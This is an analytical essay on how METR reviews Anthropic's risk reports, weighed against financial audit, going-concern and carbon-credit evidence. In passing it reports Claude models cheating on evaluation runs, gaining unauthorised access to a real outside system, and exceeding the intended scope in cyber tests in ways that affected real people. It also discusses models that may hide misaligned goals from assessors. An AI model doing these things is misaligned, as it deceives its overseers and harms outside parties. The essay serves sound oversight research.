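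METR agreed with Anthropic that "catastrophic sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is low". Its main disagreement was over the possibility that Opus 4 reasons about misaligned goals "instinctually", without writing anything down, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. Its assessment relied in part on Anthropic's estimates of how far the company had scaled up training between models, which METR could not directly verify.

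METR next reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It again saw the unredacted text, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. The terms gave Anthropic a general right to veto publication as well as to redact. Anthropic did not use the veto, but METR rephrased one minor criticism to reveal less about changes in training. METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

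METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had more doubts about the argument. It gave a verdict of "Uncertain" on one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals" from the company's assessment. METR expected that the model could recognise artificial tests, and knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring time horizons, for example, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. It also found little convincing evidence of limits on what the model could do.

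METR could doubt a main claim and still accept the conclusion partly because it had evidence from outside the report. The public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would otherwise have been less confident. But this evidence covers only incidents that somebody noticed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a test in January. Anthropic did not discover this until August, after collecting transcripts to share with METR. METR's statement was still correct because it referred only to public use, but the absence of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed.

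### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

In May 2026 METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's report.

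Much of the criticism concerned the survey of 16 employees that Anthropic had mainly relied on. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low, because 16 employees who each put it at 40% would all have chosen "unlikely".

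Three of the surveyed employees initially thought that the model was likely to meet the threshold, and two thought that it already did. Anthropic followed up with these five and said that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But even without pressure, following up only on the alarming answers can bias a survey, because nobody corrects the misunderstandings that made other answers too reassuring.

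METR also questioned the step from the survey to the conclusion. Anthropic had considered only whether the model could do the whole job, but progress could also accelerate dramatically if AI systems ran all the experiments and wrote all the code while people chose the direction of research.

The confidential material that Anthropic shared provided meaningful further evidence that the risk was low, but METR also needed its own tests and the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was substantially automating a dangerous field of science. The lack of such reports supports METR's conclusion in May, but a developer deciding whether to release a model cannot rely on evidence from after the release. In the terms that auditors use for forecasts, METR found that the claim was probably true but that Anthropic's report did not provide a reasonable basis for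 it.

Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR published one version based on the original report and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

### Low risk, but possibly past the threshold

METR put very different amounts of work into its two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the argument about misalignment, including the claim that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions.

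The review of the section on automated research, published on 5 November, came out of a much deeper investigation into how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information, under the approach to transparency METR had set out on 14 October.

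METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These judgments are consistent because an early warning threshold is useful only if a model reaches it before the risk becomes high. Whether a model has crossed the threshold still matters when the risk is low, because crossing it triggers obligations under the company's policy.

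The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also gave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described AI as significantly accelerating the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said it seemed "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

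The public sentence may have been accurate, but a reader could as easily have assumed an estimate of 1.3 as one of 1.97. The threshold was a factor of two, so the omission could have been material. An auditor who compared the two versions would have had good reason to ask Anthropic to publish the estimate, or at least to say that it was close to the threshold.

### The effect of redactions

METR published its full assessment of the acceleration on the same day. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

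The public evidence centres on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that, by this measure, METR found progress since October 2025 to be 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers who have only these figures could believe that progress has barely accelerated or that its pace has nearly tripled. Mowshowitz believes METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish, and he may be right, but readers can't check this.

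Even an agreed estimate of the acceleration might not show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because the threshold compares progress with what would have happened without significant help from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, if progress is now twice the old rate, it would have been 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and the ratio is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, which is below the threshold. If progress is three times the old rate, the ratio is about 2.1, which is above it. Since the evidence allows both results, "plausible" is a fair description of it.

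Financial auditors also keep most of their evidence confidential. Readers can accept this because auditors follow binding rules on independence, regulators inspect their work, and investors can sometimes sue them. METR has no comparable system behind it, so it depends more on showing its evidence. Before the assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, made a similar argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that outsiders should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should have to trust their scientific judgment as little as possible. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can easily tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one.

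Anthropic's commercial reason for the redactions is understandable, and publishing the details might have sped up AI development elsewhere. A regulator or a second group of reviewers could examine the full evidence without either problem. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the unredacted report.

### Anthropic's finding in November

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said the finding was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models.

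The policy allows this, because the threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects the doubling. By relying on expectations, the company could declare the threshold met without answering METR's question about whether its July models had already crossed it. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's reading of METR's assessment and the policy, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

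An auditor could not confirm in November that the expected acceleration would happen, but could investigate when Anthropic began to expect it. Dated forecasts, planning documents and minutes would be the main evidence. If the company's forecasts in July had shown progress doubling, the "expect" part of the threshold would have applied then, and the August report would have needed to say so. If the forecasts changed in the autumn, the auditor could ask which new results had changed them.

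The finding may also affect later reviews, because an external review can be required when a risk report covers a model past this threshold. It is unclear how that rule applies when the company has met the threshold because of models it has not built yet.

### METR's opinions and assurance opinions

METR's "We agree" is a positive statement, like a reasonable assurance opinion, but the work behind its early reviews was closer to limited assurance. METR mostly read documents, asked questions and followed up on answers that seemed incomplete. It does not assign its reviews a level of assurance, so readers must judge from the description of the work how well supported a verdict is. An auditor could not give either level of assurance on the claim that a risk is "very low" without criteria for those words. METR described the sabotage risk as "low" in the summary of its pilot review and "very low"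 in the main text, without explaining any difference.

METR's reviews are more detailed than a standard audit opinion and include verdicts on individual claims. The table shows the number of these verdicts for the first three reviews, using the updated version of the May review.

| Review | Claims | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
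| Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Automated research, May 2026 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

METR did not record outright disagreement with any of these 36 claims. But the counts are misleading for the May review, in which METR agreed with four of the five claims while finding the evidence for the main one inadequate. METR grades the reasoning and the information separately from its agreement, so a reader who looked only at the last column of its tables would miss the most important criticism.

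METR also publishes more about how a report changed. Companies often correct their accounts during an audit, and readers normally see only the corrected version. After METR criticised the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic's revisions resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published a review of each version, so readers can see how good Anthropic's argument was before METR helped improve it. METR recommended that readers use its review of the original.

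Some of METR's conclusions would be hard to express as audit opinions. In May METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion despite the kind of flaw that would oblige an auditor of a forecast to give an adverse opinion or withdraw. It could do this because it was free to use other evidence and give its own view of the risk. Such a review is useful to a government that wants to know how dangerous a model is, but less useful for holding the developer to a standard of proof, because the reviewer may agree with the conclusions of weak and strong reports alike.

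Given the findings of the November review, an auditor could not have given even limited assurance that the July models were below the threshold. That would mean writing that nothing had come to their attention to suggest otherwise, which an auditor can't do if they think it plausible that the models had crossed it. An adverse opinion would also be wrong, since METR did not find that they had crossed it. The auditor would probably have to disclaim an opinion, and unless they explained why, readers would learn less from the disclaimer than they did from the word "plausible".

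An assurance standard would add discipline that METR's reviews lack. It would require the auditor and the developer to settle criteria for "low" before starting, and the auditor to follow recognised rules on independence and quality control. It would also limit the conclusions the auditor could give when the evidence was inadequate. METR currently makes most of these choices itself or negotiates them with Anthropic.

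### What METR does not claim to assure

When METR published the pilot review, it explained that it had criticised Anthropic's case and had not built its own for or against safety. It had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and it acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. Lucas Sato of METR described its earlier report on GPT-5 as "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact", and for that reason considered it reasonable for OpenAI to review the text.

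Cotra doubts that verification is the right aim at present. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would prefer evaluators to form hypotheses and gather new evidence, as scientists do. Her approach seems right for claims about overall risk. But METR's ordinary checking, which didn't require a settled science of AI risk, led Anthropic to correct its account of the pressure on the model's reasoning and revealed that one survey participant had not answered the question.

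### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wants to narrow the gap between what outsiders and its own staff know about its systems. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. The company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

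Ending the veto removes an obvious way to suppress a bad review. The earlier arrangements offered partial protection because METR could tell the public that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report and the February report, so people could have noticed if a review never appeared. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of several companies, explains that any company could withdraw partway through for any reason. In that study, METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. The November terms were better for readers because METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

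Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. Reviewers with different expertise could cover parts of a risk report that METR leaves out. In its May review, for example, METR did not examine the sections on chemical and biological weapons, because it lacked the relevant expertise.

The UK AI Security Institute has published independent findings about an incident involving an Anthropic model, though not about a risk report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the institute's cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5, in which the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In October the institute and Anthropic each published a report on this behaviour. Readers can compare the two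 reports, and the institute did not depend on Anthropic for records of the tests. But the institute had run the tests and deliberately left internet access on, so it was partly investigating the results of its own decisions.

### METR's independence

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to decline to review Anthropic. Gyges also notes that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

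METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers valuable enough to compromise its independence. METR is also indirectly linked to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main donors have invested in the company. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR split off from, as well as a RAND Corporation programme that has given METR $10 million. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic, is married to its president, and was one of four people who wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed.

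Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports a similar concern among some government officials and executives, who consider existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at the companies are well suited to evaluating models.

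METR refuses payment, which is an advantage over ordinary auditing, where the client usually pays the auditor. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used Anthropic's free tokens mostly for data analysis during the acceleration assessment. METR has also published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, including that a report did not support its main claim and that models may have crossed a threshold. These conclusions are evidence that METR does not simply approve what it receives. The concern about personal ties remains, because accountants' rules require auditors to avoid relationships that would make a reasonable outsider doubt them, whether or not those relationships affect the result.

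Gyges's objection about power is harder to answer by changing reviewers. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could withdraw it. A different non-profit, or an accounting firm with no social ties to the company, would be in the same position unless a law or an enforceable contract guaranteed its access.

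## How accurate such opinions have been and how readers understand them

METR has published too few reviews, and too recently, for anyone to calculate how often its conclusions are right. But auditors have given opinions on predictions for decades, and researchers have compared some of those opinions with what happened.

### Reviewed and audited profit forecasts

A company going public may publish a profit forecast in its prospectus, and has an obvious reason to make it optimistic. In Canada, accountants used to review these forecasts, which corresponds roughly to limited assurance. A 1989 regulation required them to audit the forecasts instead, which is closer to reasonable assurance. *Bias and Accuracy of Management Earnings Forecasts* (McConomy, 1998) compared forecasts from the two regimes. The audited ones were significantly less optimistic, but the improvement in accuracy was only marginally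 significant.

Forecasts can be unbiased and still inaccurate. Suppose two companies each forecast a profit of £100,000, and one earns £80,000 while the other earns £120,000. The average error is zero, so there is no bias, but each forecast was wrong by 20%. An auditor can reduce bias by rejecting assumptions that are already too hopeful on the day of the report, but can do little about a strike or a recession that nobody foresees. McConomy's result is therefore roughly what one would expect if auditors can judge whether an assumption is reasonable but can't tell whether it will come true. It is also some of the best evidence that the higher level of assurance makes a practical difference to forecasts.

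The size of the difference is harder to establish. Levinson's master's thesis, *An Analysis of the Accuracy and Determinants of Earnings Forecasts of Companies* (2011), tabulates the results of 28 studies from 14 countries. One of them, Clarkson's *Auditor Quality and the Accuracy of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2000), covers companies joining the Toronto Stock Exchange. The average forecast in Clarkson's sample missed the actual profit by 89.3% of the forecast figure under the review rule (1984–87) and by 23.1% under the audit rule (1992–95).

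The whole improvement can't be attributed to auditing, because the rule changed for every company at once and the economy changed too. Some of the studies Levinson reviews found larger errors when economic conditions shifted suddenly. Gallery, Gallery and Linus (2011) faced a similar problem in Australia. In *The impact of regulatory reforms on the earnings forecasting behaviour*, they had to assess a new fundraising law together with a relaxation of the stock exchange's rules that let in companies with no history of profit. A simple comparison of forecasts before and after would have mixed the effects of the two changes.

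Another of Clarkson's findings is harder to attribute to the economy. Under the audit rule, clients of the six largest accounting firms made smaller forecast errors than clients of other firms. Under the review rule, there was no significant difference once Clarkson controlled for business risk. Both groups of companies faced the same economy, so the audit rule may have given the large firms a reason or an opportunity to do better work. Good forecasters may have preferred the large firms, but they could have chosen them under either rule.

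Research from other countries is less encouraging. Levinson lists four studies, including Clarkson's, that associated the largest firms with more accurate forecasts, two that associated them with less accurate ones, and nine that found no clear link. Across all the studies she tabulates that measured average error, the median was 41.5%. Such percentages can exaggerate the size of an error, because a company that forecasts a profit of £10,000 and earns £40,000 has an error of 300%, even if £30,000 is trivial for a business of its size. Even so, investors who treated these forecasts as reliable would often have been badly wrong.

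For her own study, Levinson examined 67 companies that joined a South African exchange for young and small firms, each of which had to forecast its profits for two years. The average error rose from 43.4% in the first year to 103% in the second. The companies underestimated their profits by 6.6% on average in the first year but overestimated them by 33.6% in the second, perhaps because it is easier to stay optimistic about a year that nobody can check soon.

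These studies support having auditors examine AI predictions that contain a number and a date, such as a forecast of next month's test score. AI developers resemble companies selling shares, since both want outsiders to accept a favourable account of the future. But the Canadian auditors examined a figure that accounting rules defined, and everyone knew the actual result within about a year. The studies therefore do not show whether an audit would make the claim that "the risk is low" less optimistic.

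A developer can also influence the result it has predicted. A company that has forecast a profit can postpone some spending to reach it, and a developer that has forecast a low score on a dangerous-capability test can try less hard to draw out the model's abilities. *Audit quality and attributes of management earnings forecasts* (Chi and Ziebart, 2017) suggests that higher-quality audits may restrain companies from manipulating their profits but lead managers to issue less accurate and less informative forecasts. If AI developers reacted the same way, they might replace "the model will score below 70%" with "we do not expect a significant change", and an auditor who counted only false predictions would record this as an improvement.

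### Warnings that a company may fail

Companies normally prepare their accounts on the assumption that the business is a going concern, meaning that it will keep operating for the foreseeable future. If an auditor has serious doubts about this, the audit report must contain a warning. This warning is the closest thing in ordinary auditing to an opinion on the risk of a disaster, and researchers have studied it intensively. *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty* (Geiger, Gold and Wallage, 2021) updated a 2013 review by Carson and colleagues and added another 172 papers.

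Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues, in *Reward for failure*, examined the last audit reports of the 250 largest publicly traded British companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022. Three in four contained no warning that the company might fail. Some of these omissions look hard to excuse, because auditors had warned about only 20 of the 39 companies that had both made a loss and owed more than they owned. A lack of information rarely seems to explain the missing warnings, since auditors had qualified their opinion, disclaimed one or given an adverse one in only 8 of the 250 reports.

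ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, replied that audit quality has risen since the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018. It also objected that the Sheffield researchers had neglected the responsibility of company directors and the government's decision to abandon audit reforms. Both may well have contributed to the collapses, but neither explains why an auditor who could see losses and negative net assets would give no warning.

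American auditors have done somewhat better. Ryu and Clifton found in *Changes in auditing/accounting standards and auditor's going concern reporting* that auditors had warned about 227 of the 462 companies (49%) that went bankrupt between 1990 and March 2020. For the four largest accounting firms, the rate fell from 52% in the first period studied to 26.5% in the last, after new standards had expanded the duties of both managers and auditors. The last figure is based on only 34 bankruptcies, so the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 43%, but there is no sign that the new standards helped these firms warn more often.

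Studies that start with failed companies can't show how often auditors warned about companies that survived. Bosman's *Accountability under pressure* combined data on Dutch bankruptcies with a regulator's annual survey of the whole audit market, which made it possible to count both kinds of apparent error, failures without a warning and warnings that no failure followed. The periods in the table run from the date of the accounts, and the rows on warnings cover the financial years 2012 to 2018.

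| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Bankrupt companies with an audit opinion for their last year that contained no warning | 39 of 62 (63%) |
| Opinions without a warning that preceded a bankruptcy within 12 months | 39 of 137,838 (0.03%) |
| Warnings that preceded a bankruptcy within 12 months | 20 of 2,716 (0.7%) |
| Warnings with no bankruptcy within 36 months | 2,503 of 2,716 (92%) |

Both figures are correct, but a critic could use the first row to argue that Dutch auditors miss most failures, while an auditor could use the second to argue that they almost never do. Bankruptcies followed only 0.31% of the audits in the study, so an auditor who never warned anybody would have been right 99.7% of the time despite missing every bankruptcy.

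Companies that received a warning were about 26 times as likely to go bankrupt within 12 months as companies that did not (0.74% against 0.028%), though most of the warned companies survived. This ratio is rough because most companies heading for bankruptcy never filed an audit opinion for their last year.

If AI catastrophes are rare, a reviewer who agrees with every claim that the risk is low will likewise nearly always appear to be right. METR's first three reviews contained no outright disagreement, and no catastrophe has occurred since, but neither fact shows whether METR can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Its criticisms of particular arguments are better evidence of its skill.

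Some apparent errors are not mistakes. Geiger and colleagues point out that auditing standards have never required auditors to predict whether a company will survive, so a company's survival does not prove that the warning was wrong. The owners may have responded to the warning by finding new investors. Bosman adds that a company can also fail because of something even a perfect auditor could not have known. A warning about an AI model would be even harder to judge. If a reviewer reported that a model had probably crossed a threshold, and nothing went wrong after the developer strengthened its safeguards, the warning might have been a false alarm or might have prevented a disaster.

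### Why auditors hesitate to warn

Either kind of error can hurt an auditor. Companies that receive a warning and survive are significantly more likely to change auditors, according to research that Geiger and colleagues cite, while auditors who give no warning before a failure risk lawsuits and damage to their reputation. Clients have good reason to resist warnings, since earlier studies that Shipman, Swanquist and Whited discuss suggest that investors react strongly and negatively to them. Auditors also worry that a warning could push a weak company into bankruptcy. Bosman thinks people exaggerate this danger, since 92% of the Dutch warnings were not followed by a bankruptcy within three years.

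Evaluators of AI developers face less balanced pressures than auditors do. An evaluator could lose its access if it publishes an unwelcome conclusion, but it faces much less legal risk than an auditor if it misses a danger. Most of its incentive to warn therefore has to come from concern for its reputation.

An auditor can also recognise a danger without the public hearing about it. In June 2014, Deloitte privately warned the managers of the Dutch fashion company Mexx that the company might not survive. Mexx went bankrupt the following March, and by then the public register had received only its unaudited accounts for 2013. Another Dutch company, Partner Logistics, at least disclosed in its draft accounts that its auditor was still considering what to write about the company's survival. Since 2023, Dutch auditors have had to inform the works council, which represents employees, when they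 include a warning in an opinion, but Bosman notes that this does not help if the auditor never issues an opinion.

Even a count of public warnings doesn't show how large the failures were. The 25 largest bankruptcies in Bosman's sample account for €11.4 billion of the €15.7 billion in creditors' claims, and in 17 of them the company's last filed accounts carried no warning from the auditor. Some of those accounts were two or three years old at the time of the bankruptcy. An auditor who correctly warned about a hundred corner shops and missed one multinational could be right in nearly every case and still miss most of the losses. A record of accurate opinions on minor AI incidents could mislead in the same way.

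A warning also becomes less useful if too many companies receive one. *Going concern opinions*, by the software company Ideagen, reports that 19.6% of the American audit opinions it covers for the 2025 financial year contained one. The rate was 36% for smaller companies but 0.3% for the largest. Over 70% of the warnings repeated one from the year before, so most of the companies that received one had already survived at least a year after an earlier warning. An investor would learn much less from a fifth annual warning about a small company than from a warning about one of the largest. AI developers would create the same problem if they wrote "we cannot rule out" a crossing for every new model.

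### Carbon credits and imaginary baselines

Carbon-offset projects are a harsher test of validation because their central claim depends on what emissions would have been without the project, which no one can observe. A project earns credits for reducing emissions below an estimate of that level, called the baseline. The company behind the project normally hires an accredited validator to check the baseline and the rest of the plan against a crediting programme's rules.

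Suppose a forest project predicts that loggers would clear 1,000 hectares without it. They clear 200, so the project receives credit for saving 800. But if similar unprotected forests in the region lost the equivalent of only 300 hectares, the project saved about 100, and seven-eighths of its credits correspond to no forest saved. A validator could still have measured the 200 hectares correctly and approved a baseline that followed every rule.

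*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) combined 14 rigorous studies of 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar schemes that earned no credits. It estimated that less than 16% of the credits issued to the projects represented real emission reductions. By project type, the estimate was 68% for destroying one potent industrial gas, 25% for preventing deforestation and 11% for efficient cooking stoves. It found no statistically significant reduction for wind power in China. The projects had received nearly a billion tonnes' worth of credits, about a fifth of all those issued at the time, so the result may not hold for the rest.

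Much of the fault may lie with programme rules that allowed generous baselines, rather than with careless validators. A validator could apply such rules correctly and still approve a misleading claim. The companies behind the projects also profited from high baselines and usually paid the validators, while buyers who wanted cheap credits had little reason to complain. Probst and colleagues measured the final result, so their figures can't separate these causes.

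Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress also depends on a baseline, the rate of progress without significant help from AI. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could choose a high estimate of that rate, just as a forest project can choose a high estimate of the logging that would happen without it. Researchers could later correct the forest baseline by looking at similar forests with no project. No similar AI company does its research without AI, so a bad estimate could go uncorrected for much longer.

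### What readers take from the wording

Accurate opinions are of little use if readers misunderstand them. The usual complaint is that people expect more than auditors can reasonably deliver. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020), a review of the research, describes such expectations among users of accounts.

Forecasts seem to be an exception. Schelluch and Gay (2006), in *Assurance provided by auditors’ reports on prospective financial information*, compared the beliefs of auditors, forecast users and forecast preparers. The auditors considered forecasts more reliable, and thought auditors had more responsibility for them, than either of the other groups did. The study did not compare these beliefs with how forecasts turned out, so it can't show who was right. Given the errors Levinson reports, the users had good reason to be sceptical.

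The auditors may have been more confident because they knew how much work lay behind a report, but their confidence could also reflect bias. People who have spent weeks testing an argument may come to find it more convincing than they should, and a reviewer who has spent months inside an AI company could be especially vulnerable to this. The public would then receive a sincere but overconfident opinion, even if readers understood it correctly.

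The wording affected what participants believed, and they could tell that a positive opinion gave more assurance than a negative one, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use both. But the shareholders' answers suggested that including a negative opinion on the assumptions in a report described as an audit might confuse readers and fail to give investors what they wanted. This somewhat supports the concern that readers will struggle with a report that mixes levels of assurance.

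It is also easier to tell two levels of assurance apart than to know what each one covers. A reader might correctly rank "in our opinion" above "nothing has come to our attention" and still believe that both refer to whether the forecast will come true. For an AI safety claim, misunderstanding what the assurance covers would probably be more dangerous than confusing the levels. Someone who reads that an auditor has given reasonable assurance on a developer's classifiers could conclude that the auditor considers the model safe.

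Auditors could test for such mistakes before they choose their wording. In *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, Low and Boo (2012) designed an experiment around sentences that explicitly contrast how much evidence the auditor collected and how much assurance it provides. They gave different participants different types of report and measured how much assurance the participants thought the auditor had given. An AI evaluator could adapt this design by giving officials and insurers different versions of the same opinion, then asking what the auditor had checked and how likely they now thought the model was to be below its threshold. If a group that read a limited assurance opinion on one safeguard became much more confident about the whole model, the wording would need to change.

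The results for investors may not carry over to officials who decide whether a model may be used in a hospital or a ministry. Professional investors see many forecasts and find out within a year or so how good they were, so they can learn how much to rely on an auditor's report. These officials have probably never read an assurance opinion on an AI model before, and they may never find out whether the one they used was sound.

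### Learning from events that rarely happen

Researchers can judge profit forecasts quickly because every company eventually reports a profit or a loss. If forecast errors typically vary by about 30 percentage points around their average, the average error in a sample of 36 companies would be uncertain by only about 5 points (30 ÷ √36). Researchers could then detect an optimistic bias of 10 points or more from a single year of share offerings.

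Bankruptcies are much rarer, but Dutch auditors carry out about 20,000 of these audits a year, enough for Bosman to find 572 bankruptcies in nine years. If there had been only five companies with the same bankruptcy rate, he would have had to wait about 64 years on average for the first one. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and the worst outcomes they assess have never happened.

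A run of years without a catastrophe provides little information about which risk estimate is right. Suppose two reviewers assess the same developer, and one puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per year while the other puts it at 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.9% if the first reviewer is right and 90.4% if the second is. A reader who initially thought both equally likely to be right should, after ten safe years, give the first a 52% chance of being right. Reaching 95% would take almost 300 safe years, and only if the risk stayed constant. AI models change every few months, so most of that record would concern systems no longer in use.

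A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, since it would be 100 times as likely in a given year on the second reviewer's estimate. But it would come too late to help the people who had relied on the first reviewer's. Financial regulators can let some companies fail and improve the auditing rules afterwards, as American legislators did after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. After a sufficiently bad AI catastrophe, there may be no opportunity to improve the rules.

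Smaller events can provide some of the missing information. The classifier gap for Anthropic's contractors, for example, led the company to correct an earlier risk rating without a disaster. A regulator or an evaluator could record such corrections and calculate how often later discoveries undermined an opinion's factual basis, much like counting how often companies have to correct accounts that an auditor has approved.

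Such a record would have two weaknesses. First, a reviewer who is good at finding missing classifiers may still be poor at judging whether a model has dangerous goals, so success at one is weak evidence of skill at the other. Second, the number of corrections depends on how hard people look for mistakes, and a developer that deleted its records would report fewer of them.

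## What an honest opinion on a safety claim would say

It may take decades to find out which auditors are good at judging AI safety claims, but people can find out much sooner whether an opinion was honest when the auditor signed it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) offers a test. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had said in a share offering document that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued the company over alleged kickbacks from manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued it for misleading them.

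### How an opinion can mislead

The court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong, since the words "I believe" admit the possibility of error. But an opinion can still mislead investors in three ways:

- The speaker does not actually hold it.
- It contains an untrue fact. In the court's example, a chief executive believes that her company's televisions have the sharpest picture "because we use a patented technology" that competitors lack. If the company has no such technology, her sincerity does not help.
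- The speaker leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion, and a reasonable investor would have assumed something different. A company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" may mislead people if it never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers disagreed.

A developer could mislead people in the same ways with the sentence "We believe the model is below the threshold." The people who approved the sentence might privately think the model has crossed it. They might add "because it failed every test" when it passed two, or leave out that they tested only an early version. Omissions are probably the most common danger, because a developer can hide a weak basis for its claim without anyone lying.

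The duty to disclose has limits. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior colleague has doubts, the company can give its opinion without mentioning those doubts. The U.S. Supreme Court also expects investors to read an opinion together with its hedges. A company can stay within the law by disclosing the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative it is.

Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought the majority inferred too much from a statement of opinion. He argued that people who rely on an expert also rely on the expert's judgment of how much investigation is enough, so an expert who sincerely thought the investigation adequate has not misled them. That may be fair to a jeweller valuing a diamond, but it suits AI auditors less well because nobody has settled how much testing is enough, and an auditor's standard may be very different from a reader's.

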